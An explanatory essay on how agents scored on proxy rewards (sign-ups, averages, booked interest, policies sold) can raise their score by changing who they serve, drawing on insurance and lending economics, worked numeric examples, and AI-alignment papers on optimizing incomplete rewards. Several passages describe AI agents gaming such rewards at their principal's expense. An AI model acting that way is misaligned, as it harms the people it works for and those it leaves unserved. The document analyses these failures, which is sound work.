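# When reward-maximizing agents select a worse population to serve

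## How an agent's choices decide whom it is scored on

Anyone who sets an offer, a price or a standard of service also influences who takes it up. A gym that advertises a free first month gets different members from a gym that advertises its coaches. This becomes a problem when an agent makes such choices on someone else's behalf and is scored on the people who respond. A salesperson, a firm or an AI system can then raise its score either by serving people better or by serving different people. Its employer may end up with customers who cost more than they bring in, or the people who most need a service may go without it. Economists have studied versions of this problem in insurance since the 1970s, and it arises wherever someone pays by the number of customers, clicks or successful cases.

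### The parties and the terms

The *agent* is whoever acts, and the *principal* is the party whose aims the agent should serve. At the gym, the principal is the owner, and the agent might be a salesperson or software that picks which offer each visitor sees. The *reward* is the measured quantity that the agent's pay or training depends on, such as a commission on each sign-up. The *true value* is what the owner wants from serving a member, including later benefits and costs: years of fees, minus refunds, staff time and unpaid bills. The *pool* is the set of people the agent ends up serving, which depends on both its choices and theirs.

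A reward can seem sensible while leaving out most of the true value. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a bonus formula that a large American bank tried on some of its small-business loan officers in 2005. Half of an officer's score came from the dollars lent, a quarter from the number of loans and a quarter from the speed of the decision. A review after approval limited unsatisfactory underwriting to 5% of an officer's approvals, but the score did not include repayment, on which the bank's profit depended.

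*Adverse selection* occurs when an offer attracts or retains people who are costlier or riskier than average in ways the party making the offer cannot see. For example, a fixed-price buffet attracts people with large appetites, whom the owner cannot identify at the door. *Moral hazard* occurs when the terms of the offer change people's behavior, as when a guest with an ordinary appetite takes a third plate because it costs nothing extra. Amy Finkelstein's lecture notes, *Asymmetric Information* (2025), describe the difference as one between hidden types and hidden actions. The two are easy to confuse in data. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) explains that either one can make insured people claim more than uninsured people do, and that the remedies differ.

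American Airlines' AAirpass both attracted heavy flyers and encouraged them to fly more. The airline began selling it in 1981, offering unlimited first-class travel for life for $250,000. It expected firms to buy passes for their top employees, its former chairman Bob Crandall recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *The frequent flyer deal that was American Airlines' worst nightmare*. But the pass appealed most to people who planned to fly a great deal, and once they had it, each extra flight was free. Some flew abroad and back every other day, according to the Cato Institute's review of *Risky Business*, a book on insurance markets by Einav, Finkelstein and Ray Fisman. Raising the price to $1 million made the problem worse, because many of the lighter flyers dropped out and the heavy ones remained.

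*Advantageous selection* is the opposite of adverse selection: the people who accept an offer are cheaper or safer than average. Einav and Finkelstein give the example of American long-term care insurance. Cautious people are more likely to buy it, and they also take more precautions and are less likely to use a nursing home. Whether a bigger pool is a worse one therefore depends on who the extra people are, which has to be checked for each offer.

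A *composition effect* is the part of a change in an average that comes from a change in who is in the pool, not from a change in anyone's result. For example, the average height of a class rises when the shortest child moves away, even though nobody has grown.

### Two offers and one formula

Suppose people come in types, labelled k. A policy π (an offer, a price, an advertising plan) draws n_k(π) people of type k. Each of them adds r_k to the agent's reward and v_k to the principal's true value. Then

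reward: R(π) = Σ n_k(π) r_k

true value: V(π) = Σ n_k(π) v_k

where the sums run over all the types. The same numbers of people appear in both lines, and only the weights differ. If the agent moves from one policy to another, what counts is the change in each n_k. The agent goes wrong when the extra people a policy draws have high r and low v.

Take a shop whose agent earns one point per sign-up. A loyal customer is worth $100 to the shop over a year. A deal-seeker, who takes the opening discount and leaves, costs it $40. The agent can choose between two offers:

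| | Offer A | Offer B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal customers | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Deal-seekers | 20 | 210 | +190 |
| Sign-ups (the reward) | 100 | 300 | +200 |
| Value over the year | $7,200 | $600 | −$6,600 |

Offer B triples the reward but cuts the value by more than nine-tenths. The shop still makes an average of about $2 per customer under B, so an owner who looks only at that average might see nothing alarming. The loss comes from the 200 extra customers, who cost the shop $33 each.

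A shop can make more money even when its average customer is worth less. An offer that drew 100 loyal customers and 60 deal-seekers would bring in $7,600, which is $400 more than offer A, although the average customer would be worth $47.50 instead of $72. With these figures, growth pays as long as the extra customers include at least two loyal ones for every five deal-seekers, but offer B added only one for every nineteen.

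In the formula, selection changes the n_k, the number of people of each type, while moral hazard changes the v_k, how much each person of that type is worth. If offer B also taught the loyal customers to wait for discounts, so that each was worth $90 instead of $100, the shop would lose another $900 and end the year with a $300 loss. An owner who blamed the whole decline on the deal-seekers would overestimate how much money screening them out could recover.

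Sign-ups were a good guide to value while the shop ran offer A. An owner would have expected 300 sign-ups, at $72 each, to bring in $21,600. The breakdown of this guide is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) gives the original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for purposes of control.

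The pattern also occurs in real businesses. *When Salespeople Manage Customer Relationships* found that paying salespeople to bring in new customers did more harm through adverse selection than it added in sales, unless they also had incentives to maintain their existing customers.

### Counts pull people in, averages push them out

The shop's agent had a reward that grew with every person it added. Many agents have a reward of another kind, an average over the people they serve:

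average reward: R(π) / N(π), where N(π) = Σ n_k(π)

An agent rewarded for the average score of the people it serves can raise its reward by adding people who score above the current average and losing people who score below it, regardless of how much the service helps them. Serving more people does not in itself raise the reward.

A tutoring company might judge a branch by its pupils' average exam mark. If the branch has 60 pupils who will get 80 and 40 who will get 50, its average is 68. Tutoring adds 5 marks for each stronger pupil and 15 for each weaker one, a total improvement of 900 marks. If the manager stops offering the evening sessions that the weaker pupils rely on and they leave, the average rises to 80, but the total improvement falls to 300 marks. The rise in the average is entirely a composition effect, since no remaining pupil does any better than before. Serving only the easy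 cases to lift a measured result is known as *creaming*. The incentive can persist after the weakest pupils leave, because the average is then higher and other pupils may fall below it.

Rewarding an agent on counts or totals therefore tends to bring in too many poor matches, while rewarding it on averages tends to exclude hard cases. Fixing one problem can easily cause the other. If a shop replaced its sign-up bonus with a bonus on average profit per customer, the agent would stop choosing offer B, but it would also turn down the offer that drew 100 loyal customers and earned the shop $400 more.

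The two rewards also harm different people, so "worse" has to mean worse for someone in particular. With the count reward, the shop, which is the principal, loses $6,600, while the deal-seekers get a bargain. With the average reward, the people left out are harmed, in this case 40 pupils who each miss out on 15 marks. Whether the principal also loses depends on what it wants. A charity that exists to help struggling pupils has mostly failed at its purpose, even though its reported results look good. A company that cares only about its advertised average may have got what it hoped for, in which case the agent has served its principal well but harmed other people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), by the philosopher Travis LaCroix, argues that the useful question about AI in general is whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom,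 and at what cost".

### Why harder optimization makes an omission costlier

A shopkeeper who compares two leaflets a season may never find the offer that draws the most deal-seekers, while software that tries thousands of variants a week probably will. The reward has the same gap in both cases, but the software searches more thoroughly for policies that score well.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell generalized this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Their model describes the world by L attributes that a principal cares about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so increasing one can require reducing another. The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go. Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimization converges, it converges to a state where every omitted attribute is at its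 floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute included in the reward, and score higher, so its optimization would not yet have converged.

That alone need not hurt the principal, who may gain more from the rewarded attributes than it loses from the omitted ones. The second theorem adds two conditions. The first is, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable (technically, the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set). The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete reward eventually takes the principal's utility below any given level, though the principal may well benefit at first. In the paper's example, a content recommender is rewarded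 for advertising revenue and engagement quality but not for diversity or community well-being. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls, and it eventually falls whichever two of the four attributes the reward includes.

The model describes attributes of the world rather than types of people, but it can be applied to a pool of customers fairly easily. The reward counts the number of customers but omits how long they stay and whether they pay, and the marketing budget is the scarce resource. An agent with a fixed budget and a reward for sign-ups will move money from customers who are expensive to win to those who are cheap to win, and its reward sets no limit on this shift. This closely resembles an earlier result in economics. As *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) recounts, Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort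 from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure.

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the damage in the theorem depends on the floors being low, and gives an example in which they are not. Two goods, x and y, are worth x + y together, neither can go below zero, and resources require that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20. An agent rewarded only for x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Total value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world began with 3 of each good, but rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if it began with 2 of each, even though the agent has eliminated y. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and that the theorem doesn't show how soon the damage begins.

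Neth's replacement condition is easier to check against a real business. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Optimizing to the end then leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. A lender whose borrowers mostly repay is in that position, since no volume of new loans makes up for a pool of borrowers in which nobody repays. A firm whose customers are already worth almost nothing to it has much less to lose.

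A reward that includes everything that matters can also fail if it gives those things the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such rewards. In its example, a restaurant agent rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction can still end up buying the cheapest ingredients and giving up satisfaction altogether. The same can happen in the shop. If wrong weights give the agent $30 for each loyal customer and $10 for each deal-seeker, it earns $2,600 from offer A and $4,800 from offer B, so it still picks B. The paper proves only that rewards that fail in this way exist, and it leaves open how often training would produce one.

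So the outcome depends on how hard the agent searches as well as on how the reward is worded. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* about systems far more capable than a shop's pricing software. In their model, simple or random behavior is safe, very competent pursuit of a fixed and flawed objective is disastrous, and an agent with capabilities limited to the right level does better than either.

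## How prices and terms attract the riskiest applicants

When American Airlines raised the price of the AAirpass, the lighter flyers dropped out first. The same can happen wherever customers who cost different amounts to serve all pay the same price. Lenders and insurers are especially vulnerable because they often learn what a customer costs only months or years after agreeing to the terms.

George Akerlof made the basic argument in 1970 with the example of used cars. Owners know whether their cars are "lemons" but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw them too. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than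 its owner does, so every car should change hands. At a price of $1,000, the cars on offer are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, who refuse to pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the cars still on offer are worth an average of only $562.50 to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth at most three-quarters of that price to buyers, so none sell.

Employers can face the same problem. *Sorting in a Market for Lemons* (Cai and Gautier, 2026) models a market in which firms post wages without seeing how productive applicants are, and more productive workers have better alternatives. A firm that wants to attract only these workers has to combine a higher wage with a lower chance of getting the job.

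### Why safe borrowers leave first

A low price drives away the good cars, but with loans it is a high price that drives away the good borrowers. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed how this happens. A borrower takes a loan of B at interest rate r, puts up collateral C, and invests in a project that returns R. Then

borrower's profit: max(R − (1 + r)B, −C)

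lender's receipts: min(R + C, (1 + r)B)

A borrower loses at most the collateral if the project fails, but keeps everything above the debt if it succeeds. The lender never receives more than the agreed repayment and bears the rest of the loss when a project fails. The two payoffs always add up to the project's return, R, so for any given return, one side's gain is the other's loss.

Stiglitz and Weiss assume that the bank can distinguish projects by their average return but not by their risk, meaning how widely returns vary around that average. They therefore consider projects with the same average return and different risks. Among these, a riskier project is worth more to the borrower, who keeps the larger gains and passes much of the larger losses on to the bank. It is therefore worth less to the bank.

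At any given interest rate, only people whose projects are riskier than a certain cut-off expect to profit from a loan and apply. A higher rate reduces every borrower's expected profit. The safest applicants expected the least profit, so they drop out first and the cut-off rises. The lender earns more from each borrower who repays, but it lends to a riskier group, so its total return can fall.

Stiglitz and Weiss show that a higher interest rate can cause moral hazard as well as adverse selection, because it induces firms to choose projects that are less likely to succeed but pay more when they do. They also show that demanding more collateral can backfire beyond some point, so a lender cannot always avoid the problem by changing another term of the loan.

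### A loan at 25% and at 26%

Suppose 1,000 people each want to borrow 1 unit of money without collateral. 800 of them have safe projects, which succeed with probability 0.96 and return 1.25 if they do. The other 200 have risky projects, which succeed with probability 0.6 and return 2.0 if they do. A failed project returns nothing, so both kinds return 1.2 on average. People apply if a successful project would cover the debt. The lender cannot tell the two kinds apart and has enough money for 100 loans, which it gives to applicants chosen at random.

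At 25% interest everyone applies, although the safe borrowers only break even. Four-fifths of the loans go to safe borrowers, and the lender receives on average

0.8 × 0.96 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 1.25 = 1.11

for each loan of 1. At 26% a safe project cannot cover the debt even when it succeeds, so only the risky borrowers apply, and the lender receives 0.6 × 1.26 = 0.756.

| Interest rate | Who applies | Interest booked per loan | Lender receives per loan |
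|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Safe and risky | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| 26% | Risky only | 0.26 | 0.756 |
| 85% | Risky only | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| 100% | Risky only | 1.00 | 1.20 |

At 26%, each project still returns 1.2 on average, but borrowers keep an average of 0.444 per loan, up from 0.09 at 25%.

Now suppose an agent sets the rate and earns a reward for booked interest, the interest that borrowers agree to pay when they sign. If the agent raises the rate by one point, its reward on 100 loans rises from 25 to 26, but the lender, which is the principal, goes from a profit of 11 to a loss of 24.4. The higher reward would be visible at once, while the loss would appear only when the loans came due.

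This bad incentive depends on having more applicants than the lender can fund. If the lender had money for all 1,000 applicants, raising the rate would cut the number of loans from 1,000 to 200 and the booked interest from 250 to 52, so the agent would stay at 25%. A reward for booked interest is most dangerous when demand is strong enough for the agent to replace every safe borrower it loses with a risky one.

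Stiglitz and Weiss's main conclusion is that a queue of applicants may not push up the price in a loan market, even though a queue normally would elsewhere. If a rejected applicant offers to pay 30%, the offer reveals that the project is risky, and the lender can expect to get back only 0.78. A lender that understands this will keep the rate at 25% and turn people away, including some who look exactly like those it accepts. Economists call this *credit rationing*. More money for lending would shorten the queue, but the rate would not change until the queue had gone.

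### What happens at much higher rates

However, as the bottom rows of the table show, once the safe borrowers have left, each further increase in the interest rate earns the lender more from the risky ones. The lender's return is back to 1.11 per loan at 85% and reaches its maximum of 1.20 at 100%, where the project's entire average return goes to the lender.

Many economists had drawn the lender's return as a single hump, rising to a best rate and then falling. Wälde (2011), in *The safe are rationed, the risky not*, recounts that Lutz Arnold and John Riley corrected this picture in 2009. The return cannot have a single hump over the whole range of rates, because at the highest rate anyone will accept, the last borrowers make no profit and the lender gets everything, while at any lower rate some borrowers keep a share. Arnold and Riley also found that the return rises steadily with the rate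 when there is a continuous range of risks rather than two types, and they concluded that rationing is unlikely. The sharp drop between 25% and 26% therefore depends a good deal on the assumption that there are only two kinds of borrower.

Wälde keeps the two types and works out what competing lenders would do. They cannot all charge 100%, because there are too few risky borrowers and lenders would undercut one another. If there is enough money for all the risky borrowers but not for everyone, lenders offer loans at two equally profitable rates, which are 25% and 85% in the example. With money for 500 loans, 375 people would borrow at 25%, 300 of them safe and 75 risky. The remaining 125 risky applicants would borrow at 85%. Every risky borrower gets a loan, while 500 of the 800 safe ones do not.

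With the correction, the agent rewarded on booked interest raises the rate to 100% if nothing limits it and no rival undercuts it, which is also best for the lender. If a law or company policy caps the rate at 40%, the agent stops there, and the lender receives 0.84 per loan. The cap keeps the agent in the range where a higher rate loses money, though it doesn't cause the bad incentive.

The result also depends on all projects having the same average return. David de Meza and David Webb showed in 1987 that it can reverse when average returns differ. Suppose that safe and risky projects both return 1.5 when they succeed, still with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.6, and that everyone could make 0.1 by doing something else. The risky borrowers then stop borrowing when the interest rate reaches about 33%, while the safe ones stay until about 40%, so raising the rate from 30% to 35% would improve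 the pool. To predict whether raising its rates would leave it with safer or riskier borrowers, a lender needs to know how its borrowers differ, which it cannot learn from theory alone.

### How an insurance pool unravels

The problem is easier to graph for insurance, and Einav and Finkelstein do so with three curves. The demand curve shows the price each further customer would pay, starting with the most eager. The marginal-cost curve shows that customer's expected claims. The average-cost curve shows the expected claims per person if everyone up to that point buys. In most markets, a seller's costs depend little on who buys. In insurance, the keenest buyers are often those who expect to claim the most, so the cost curves slope downward along with demand.

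Take five customers whom an insurer cannot tell apart. Each would pay $200 more than their own expected claims, because they dislike risk.

| Customer | Would pay up to (demand) | Expected claims (marginal cost) | Average claims if everyone down to this row buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $800 | $900 |
| 3 | $800 | $600 | $800 |
| 4 | $600 | $400 | $700 |
| 5 | $400 | $200 | $600 |

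An insurer that expects all five to join might charge $600, the average of their claims. But customer 5 won't pay that, and the four who remain cost $700 on average. If the insurer raises the price to $700, customer 4 leaves and the average cost rises to $800. At $800 three customers stay, and the insurer breaks even. The demand curve meets the average-cost curve at this price, and competition between insurers tends to hold the price there. Customers 4 and 5 go without insurance even though each would have paid $200 more than they cost.

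How far a pool unravels depends on how much people value being insured. If each customer would pay only $50 more than their expected claims, three stay at a price of $600, and they cost an average of $800. Raising the price to $800 leaves two customers, who cost an average of $900, and raising it to $900 leaves only customer 1, who costs $1,000. The insurer can end up charging $1,000 to insure that one customer.

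An agent rewarded on the average premium per policy would start this process by itself. Raising the price from $800 to $850 drives out customer 3, so the average cost rises by $100 but the premium by only $50, and the insurer now loses $50 on every policy. An agent rewarded on the number of policies would instead charge $400 and sign up all five customers. They are the cheapest pool available, with an average cost of $600. The insurer would lose $200 per policy only because the price was too low, so an improving pool does not prove that the price is right.

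With advantageous selection, the cost curves slope the other way, so each new customer raises the average cost. Suppose the most eager customer is a cautious person who costs $200 to insure, the next costs $400, and so on up to $1,000. The most each would pay falls in the same order from $850 to $450, in steps of $100. Competition brings the price down to $500, at which four people buy and the insurer breaks even. The fourth would pay at most $550 for cover that costs $800 to provide, so the market insures one person too many. Cutting the price in this market attracts costlier customers, whereas in the earlier one it attracted cheaper ones. The slope of the cost curve, which an insurer can estimate from price changes, therefore matters a great deal in deciding what an agent should do.

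### Applicants whom rivals have already judged

In the cases so far, people chose between one offer and nothing. Usually they can also go to a competitor, so an agent's pool of applicants also depends on its rivals' decisions.

Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting, and three lenders estimate that chance at 7%, 10% and 13%. Each sets its interest rate based on its estimate, so the lender that guessed 7% makes the cheapest offer and wins the customer. Even if none of the lenders is biased, the winner tends to be one that was too optimistic, which is known as the *winner's curse*. A lender that checks its estimates against all its applicants may find them accurate on average and still lose money on the ones who accept.

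The curse also affects lenders that charge everyone the same rate and only decide whom to approve. Suppose there are 100 good applicants, who will repay, and 100 bad ones, who won't. A lender's test passes 80% of the good and 20% of the bad, so with no competitors it lends to 80 good borrowers and 20 bad ones. Then a rival opens that charges slightly less and uses an equally accurate test that makes its mistakes independently. Of the 100 people the first lender approves, the rival also approves 64 good borrowers and 4 bad ones, who all take its cheaper loan. The first lender keeps 16 good borrowers and 16 bad ones, so half of its borrowers will now default instead of a fifth, even though its test and rate haven't changed.

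A lender could protect itself if it knew which applicants other lenders had already turned down. But credit scores in the US and the UK mask recent applications, as *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) notes. In *Information disclosure and information acquisition in credit markets*, Siciliani and Eccles find that advertised rates are lower when credit registers record earlier loan requests, but that lenders then have less reason to invest in their own advanced screening.

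The terms one firm offers can also worsen its rivals' applicant pools. Polo, Taburet and Vo (2025), in *Screening using a menu of contracts*, found that one UK mortgage lender's menu of contracts leaves its competitors with a worse mix of borrowers.

### When lenders make the same mistakes

The example of two lenders assumed that their errors were independent. If both used the same test, the cheaper lender would take all 100 approved applicants, and the other would get no one. The number of good applicants who fail both tests would also rise from 4 to 20 out of 100. They would have to look for a lender that doesn't screen, and 20 of the 100 rejected applicants available to that lender would be good borrowers, instead of 4 of 68. Shared errors therefore make it easier to run a business that lends to anyone at a very high rate.

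Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2026), in *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies*, analyze how overlap in lenders' screening errors affects a whole credit market. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs*, their October paper holds each lender's accuracy constant at a given level of screening and varies only whether the errors overlap. When the errors are independent, rates and services vary fairly smoothly across the market. When they overlap, lenders split into three groups: some do basic screening and charge little, some screen precisely and charge more, and some don't screen at all and charge a great deal.

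An earlier draft, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, July 2025), models the mechanism. Each borrower is good or bad, and also more or less "opaque", meaning hard to assess. An opaque good borrower might have irregular paperwork that a basic check rejects, while an opaque bad one might have documents that look immaculate. Lenders pay to assess borrowers more precisely, and if one lender judges a borrower correctly, so does every more precise lender. Borrowers apply at the lowest rate first and try higher rates if they are rejected.

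This produces an exception to the winner's curse. In this model, a lender does better if less precise rivals choose before it. Those rivals mistakenly accept the bad borrowers who are hardest to detect, and they leave behind good borrowers whom only a better test can recognize. A lender still wants to choose before more precise rivals, which take the good borrowers and leave the bad. Whether a competitor worsens an agent's pool thus depends on which one screens better and on whether they make related mistakes.

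Nordqvist explains that overlapping errors can raise the average cost of borrowing even if rates fall at each level of screening skill, because more of the lending moves to the expensive groups. The same kind of composition effect raised the tutoring company's average mark. Everyone eventually gets a loan in the baseline model, so the harm to opaque borrowers comes from the price.

New screening technology can help or hurt the borrowers who pay the highest rates. The 2025 draft models AI as lowering the cost of assessing the most opaque borrowers. New lenders then compete for them, and lenders that don't screen have to lower their rates. The effect of *open banking*, which lets customers share their financial data between institutions, depends on how well it enables newcomers to screen. If they can do only very basic screening, they lend to many of the opaque bad borrowers by mistake, which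 improves the pool left for the most expensive lenders. If they can screen moderately well, they take more of the good borrowers, and the most expensive lenders' rates rise. These results follow from a model's assumptions, so a lender can use them to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how much borrowers pay today.

A lender may also accept a worse pool on purpose. *Screening with Price and Data*, another theoretical paper, fits its model to a lender that uses unconventional data. In that model, better data can raise default rates because the lender then finds it profitable to serve weaker groups of applicants. As with the shop's customers, profit can rise even as the average borrower gets worse, so a higher default rate alone does not show that an agent has failed its principal.

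Competition can also weaken screening. If a screening system costs the same however many loans a lender makes, each of many small lenders pays more per loan for it than a lender with a large share of the market would. *Competition and selection in credit markets* argues that more competition may therefore mean less screening and higher prices for risky borrowers. An agent that takes over a larger share of a market may have more reason to screen than the firms it displaced.

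### AI agents that shop for insurance

During 2026, insurers began to sell to customers' AI agents. The customer is the principal, and the agent looks for good cover at a low price. Early in the year, Insurify, an online insurance marketplace, launched a ChatGPT app that was thought to be the first of its kind (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*). By June, ChatGPT was attracting insurers on both sides of the Atlantic (Rosanes, 2026, *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers*). In August, *Plymouth Rock's ChatGPT quoting plugin puts the agent channel on notice* (Recamara, 2026) described a plugin that lets homeowners buy cover without speaking to a human sales agent.

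Companies have not opened these channels to every AI agent on equal terms. Hemenway reported in September that Insurify had blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. In October the home insurer Kin let ChatGPT obtain quotes on a homeowner's behalf, according to Recamara's *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (2026). Beinsure's *Insurtech Kin enables WebMCP to let ChatGPT shop for home insurance quotes* (2026) adds that the new route involves fewer questions. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reports that by December 3, Insurify and its competitor The Zebra had opened their marketplaces to personal AI agents. Another company, Buddy, was testing a service that also let agents buy and pay for policies, and the insurer Lemonade was preparing its own.

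We can only infer how all this affects insurers' pools. The clearest risk is a stronger winner's curse, because software can collect ten quotes about as easily as two. Suppose a customer's expected claims are $1,000, and each insurer's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $100. Every insurer charges its own estimate plus $100, and the customer picks the cheapest quote. With two insurers, the winning estimate is about $56 too low on average, so the winner still makes $44. With ten, it is about $154 too low, and the winner loses $54. Insurers could charge more to compensate, but they would need a fair idea of how many rivals had quoted. The effect would also be smaller if insurers used similar data and made similar errors.

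Insurers that ask fewer questions might miss more of the differences between applicants, although an insurer that looks up the answers elsewhere may know as much as before. It is also unclear who will use an AI agent to shop for insurance. They could be people whose insurer raised their premium after a claim, which would be adverse selection, or careful people who compare everything and rarely claim, which would be advantageous selection. An insurer can find out by comparing the later claims of customers from each channel who paid the same price for the same cover. Until those claims arrive, pricing software rewarded for selling policies will tend to show its best results among the customers whose costs it has most underestimated.

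## What was measured in lending and insurance

Credit card companies can test whether worse terms attract riskier borrowers by sending different offers to similar people and tracking who repays. One large American issuer ran such tests and gave the results to the economist Lawrence Ausubel, who analyzed them in 1999 without naming the company.

### Who answers a worse credit card offer

Al-Najjar, Besanko and Uchoa (2003) describe the procedure in *Credit Solicitations as Market Experiments in the U.S. Credit Card Industry*, a teaching case based on Ausubel's work. The issuer chose recipients using credit bureau records and, in a typical test, sent hundreds of thousands of letters offering different interest rates. People who answered the high-rate letters had a significantly worse average risk profile than those who answered the low-rate letters. Over the next 27 months, they also fell behind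 on payments and went bankrupt at significantly higher rates.

*The Importance of Adverse Selection in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and Liu, 2010) found the same pattern in several large randomized mailings by another unnamed lender. The people who accepted the worse offers had poorer credit records when they applied. This is probably because risky borrowers have trouble getting credit elsewhere, so they accept terms that safer borrowers reject.

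A lender can respond to a poor credit record by refusing the applicant or charging more. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared cardholders with the same observable risk and demographic characteristics, accounting for later economic shocks. Those who had responded to the worse offers were still significantly more likely to default. A marketing agent that checked the credit scores of its sign-ups would therefore have detected only part of the added default risk.

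The extra defaults may not all come from selection, because a higher interest rate also makes a debt harder to repay. That added burden cannot explain the poorer credit records, which predate the loans. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman later separated the two effects by changing the rates of some borrowers who had already accepted an offer.

### Bigger loans for subprime car buyers

Borrowers also reveal something about themselves when they choose how much to borrow. In *Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending* (2007), Adams, Einav and Levin studied a large American company that sold cars on credit to people with low incomes and poor credit histories. Its records covered applications, sales and repayments from 2001 to 2004. According to *Why Subprime Auto Loans Default* (2007), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the average buyer borrowed about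 $11,000, or 90% of the price, typically at 25–30% interest. More than half of the loans defaulted, most of them within a year.

The researchers estimated that lending a given buyer another $1,000 raises the default rate by about 15%. Economists class this effect of the debt itself as moral hazard. But buyers who chose to borrow an extra $1,000 defaulted about 24% more often than buyers who paid that $1,000 up front. If the larger debt accounts for 15%, selection accounts for a smaller increase of about 8% (1.24 ÷ 1.15 is about 1.08), because the buyers who chose larger loans were already more likely to default.

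Buyers wanted bigger loans partly because they were short of cash. Sales were almost 50% higher in February, when tax rebates arrived, than in other months, and buyers cared much more about the down payment than about the price of the car. An agent rewarded for sales would quickly learn that lower down payments increase sales, but lowering them would also make each loan larger and attract the buyers least able to repay.

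Adams and colleagues found that the riskiest borrowers wanted the largest loans, but charging people according to their risk offset much of this selection. Credit scoring does less about the effect of loan size itself, since even a correctly assessed borrower is more likely to default on a larger debt.

### Customers who stay when their risk changes

A lender's pool also changes after customers join, because some become riskier, others become safer, and any of them may leave. *Adverse retention* occurs when the customers who stay are riskier or costlier than those who leave.

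The American CARD Act of 2009 made this measurable by limiting lenders' ability to raise interest rates for existing credit card customers. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, examined monthly records from lenders that held about 90% of the country's general-purpose card balances. The share of accounts with debt that had at least one discretionary rate increase a year fell from around half before the restrictions took effect in February 2010 to almost none afterwards.

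Before the Act, lenders charged about 0.3 percentage points more for each 10-point reduction in a customer's credit score, whether the score was low when the account opened or fell later. After the Act, a score 10 points lower at opening still raised a new customer's rate by 0.26 percentage points, but a later 10-point drop raised an existing customer's rate by only 0.07.

Suppose two people with the same score open cards at 15%, and then one score rises by 50 points and the other falls by 50. At the prices Nelson measured after the Act, the safer customer now pays about 14.65% but could get a new card at 13.7%, so has a reason to leave. The riskier one pays 15.35% but would pay 16.3% elsewhere, so has a reason to stay. Customers did respond this way: for each percentage point by which an existing card's rate was too low for the customer's new risk, the chance that the customer stopped borrowing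 on it fell by 0.7 percentage points a quarter.

Before the Act, riskier customers could be more profitable for the lender. When borrowers with good scores paid a bill less than 30 days late, lenders went on to lose 10% of their balances to default over a year, compared with 4% for ordinary accounts. But lenders also collected 21% of the balances in interest and fees, compared with 13%. The late payers were slightly more profitable, returning 10.7% against 9.8%. Among borrowers with poor scores, the same behavior predicted a small loss, even though it also led lenders to charge more. A customer's value thus depends on what the lender is allowed to do after learning more, and an agent trained on records from before the Act would have overvalued some of these people afterward.

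The restrictions also affected people opening new accounts. Lenders now had to set a long-term rate before they knew who would become risky, and the riskiest applicants had more reason to apply because they could expect a better rate later. Nelson fitted a model to the market before the Act and then imposed the new rules on it, which separates their effects from those of the recession. In the model, people with the same credit score differ in risk in ways that only their own lender learns. The safest subprime borrowers were less risky than their low scores suggested, and prices rose above what over 30% of those in this group who had been borrowing were willing to pay. As they left, the average cost of lending to subprime customers rose.

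Most customers still gained. The average price borrowers paid fell at every credit score, partly because people who faced higher prices stopped borrowing. Among subprime borrowers, those whose scores had recently fallen gained the most, because they kept the rates they had got with better scores. Young people looking for a first card were more likely to lose out.

Agarwal and Chomsisengphet, with other colleagues, compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the Act did not cover. They estimated that the Act's limits on fees saved consumers $11.9 billion a year, and they found no fall in the amount of credit. The two studies are compatible because total lending can stay the same while the safest subprime customers borrow less and riskier ones borrow more, a change that an agent tracking only the total would miss.

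### When customers must agree to a higher credit limit

Banks in Canada used to raise credit card limits without asking customers. Since April 2011, they have needed a customer's express consent for each increase. The rule protects people from debt they do not want, but it also means the increases go to those who agree to them.

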